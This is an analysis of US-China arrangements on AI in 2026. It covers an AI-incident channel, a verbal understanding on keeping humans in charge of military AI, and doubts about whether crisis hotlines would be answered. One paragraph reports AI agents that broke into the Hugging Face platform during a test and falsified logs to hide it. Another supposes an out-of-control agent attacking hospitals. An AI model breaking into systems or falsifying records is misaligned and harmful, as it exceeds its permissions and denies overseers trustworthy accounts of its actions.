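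Trump and Xi described their aims differently. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave SI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Xi called for AI development to stay "always under human control" (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). Two days after China published its statement, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was ready to keep talking to the United States and wanted the UN to play a central role in governing AI (Xinhua, *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部*, 2026). The Action Plan proposes to counter China in several international bodies, including the UN.

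The White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover or what each side would have to disclose, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and who would be at each end of the channel. A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union was more specific. The two countries promised to notify each other at once of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war.

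Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the channel to deal mostly with cyber incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent that breaks into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson would also include deliberate attacks with AI, and wants both leaders told quickly about any incident that involves nuclear command systems.

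A crisis channel can only pass on what a government knows. Triolo points out that both countries would first need rules that make AI companies report serious incidents. California has such a rule, but it generally gives developers 15 days to tell a state office, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

The attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how long it can take to establish the facts. During a test, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the platform and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. The attack ended on 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. If the target had been a Chinese government network, the Chinese government could have asked the United States on the first day whether this was an American attack. American officials could truthfully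 have said no, but it would have taken them a week to be able to explain what had happened.

### The Shenzhen understanding on military AI

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Trump said afterward that they would do "some joint guardrails" on AI, but did not say what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

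Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that no major operation should start "without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

No written statement from the talks contains this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese account, Xi said the two countries should guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control (UDN, *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*). That account includes no specific limits on military systems. The only public evidence for the military part of the agreement is therefore what one American official told a television channel.

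If Bessent's account is accurate, the two presidents reserved the gravest military actions for human decision, adopting an idea from Superintelligence Strategy that is missing from the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. But a human can be "involved" without explicitly approving an attack. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. If one approval covers a whole campaign, software could choose every target after the first day. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

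Both governments had confirmed a round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent had said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Neither government appears to have published an account of the round by early December, so it is uncertain whether it took place.

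### Whether any of this covers drones

The September statements on AI do not mention drones or autonomous weapons. A stray drone could count as an AI incident if its software caused the error, but nothing published confirms this. The two governments also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). That work would be the more natural place to address drones.

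| Event | Arrangement that might cover it | Public status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent breaks into the other country's computers | AI-incident channel | Agreed in September; no published starting date or definition of an incident |
| A military drone strays across a disputed line | Military crisis communications | Both sides agreed in September to speed up the work |
| Software starts a major attack without a person | Shenzhen understanding | Known from Bessent's remarks; no written text |
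| One side misunderstands how the other tests and controls AI | AI dialogue | One round held in September; no public account of a second |

By late 2026 the United States and China had agreed on a hotline and regular exchanges, but the agreement covered AI in general and relied on officials who normally negotiate tariffs. A treasury secretary cannot quickly find out why a Navy drone is flying over a Chinese island. The agreement therefore supplies only part of what was missing in 2025. Supplying the rest would require a line between the two armed forces that covers unmanned aircraft, with someone on duty who can tell whether a drone is malfunctioning or following orders.

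The agreement goes further than the paper in one respect, because the paper proposes hotlines only for drones. The incident channel seems best suited to cyberattacks, but it fits badly with deterrence by covert sabotage. Suppose an American training run fails for no clear reason and officials use the channel to ask Beijing whether China was responsible. If China did sabotage the run, it must admit it, lie or refuse to answer. If it lied and the lie were exposed, American officials would be much less likely to believe its next explanation, even if that one were honest.

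### Whether anyone would answer

China has a record of leaving American calls unanswered. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy surveillance plane near the island of Hainan, and the American ambassador could not reach the right officials for hours. China canceled several kinds of military talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and most did not resume for more than a year. After American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

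Chinese officials have long suspected that hotlines mainly make it safer for American forces to operate close to China. An officer in Beijing may also not dare to say anything to an American before the leadership has agreed on a position, which can take days. Both problems would also apply to crisis communication about AI.

The record gives strong reason not to expect a conversation in the first hours of a crisis, but less reason to reject a channel for written warnings, which can help even if nobody replies. If an American company lost control of an AI agent that was attacking Chinese hospitals, China would need the technical details to stop it, so its officials would have good reason to read the message. They could act on it without settling who was to blame or conceding anything about Taiwan.

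Triolo thinks a channel could stay useful in tense periods, as long as both sides can protect the sensitive information they share. That condition is hard to meet because a useful warning may reveal a flaw that the other side could exploit. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the modest September results might be close to the most the relationship can currently support. He still considered the dialogue worthwhile as a confidence-building measure.

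The AI dialogue's link to trade is another weakness. In September, Bessent and He Lifeng held the dialogue as part of their trade negotiations, and AsiaOne reports that the survival of the two countries' tariff truce seemed to depend on a meeting between Trump and Xi in Miami in mid-December. If the truce collapses, either side could suspend the dialogue in protest, as Beijing did with the military talks in 2022. The incident channel would be easier to keep open during a trade dispute if it had its own technical staff, as Triolo suggests, and were tested on a fixed schedule.
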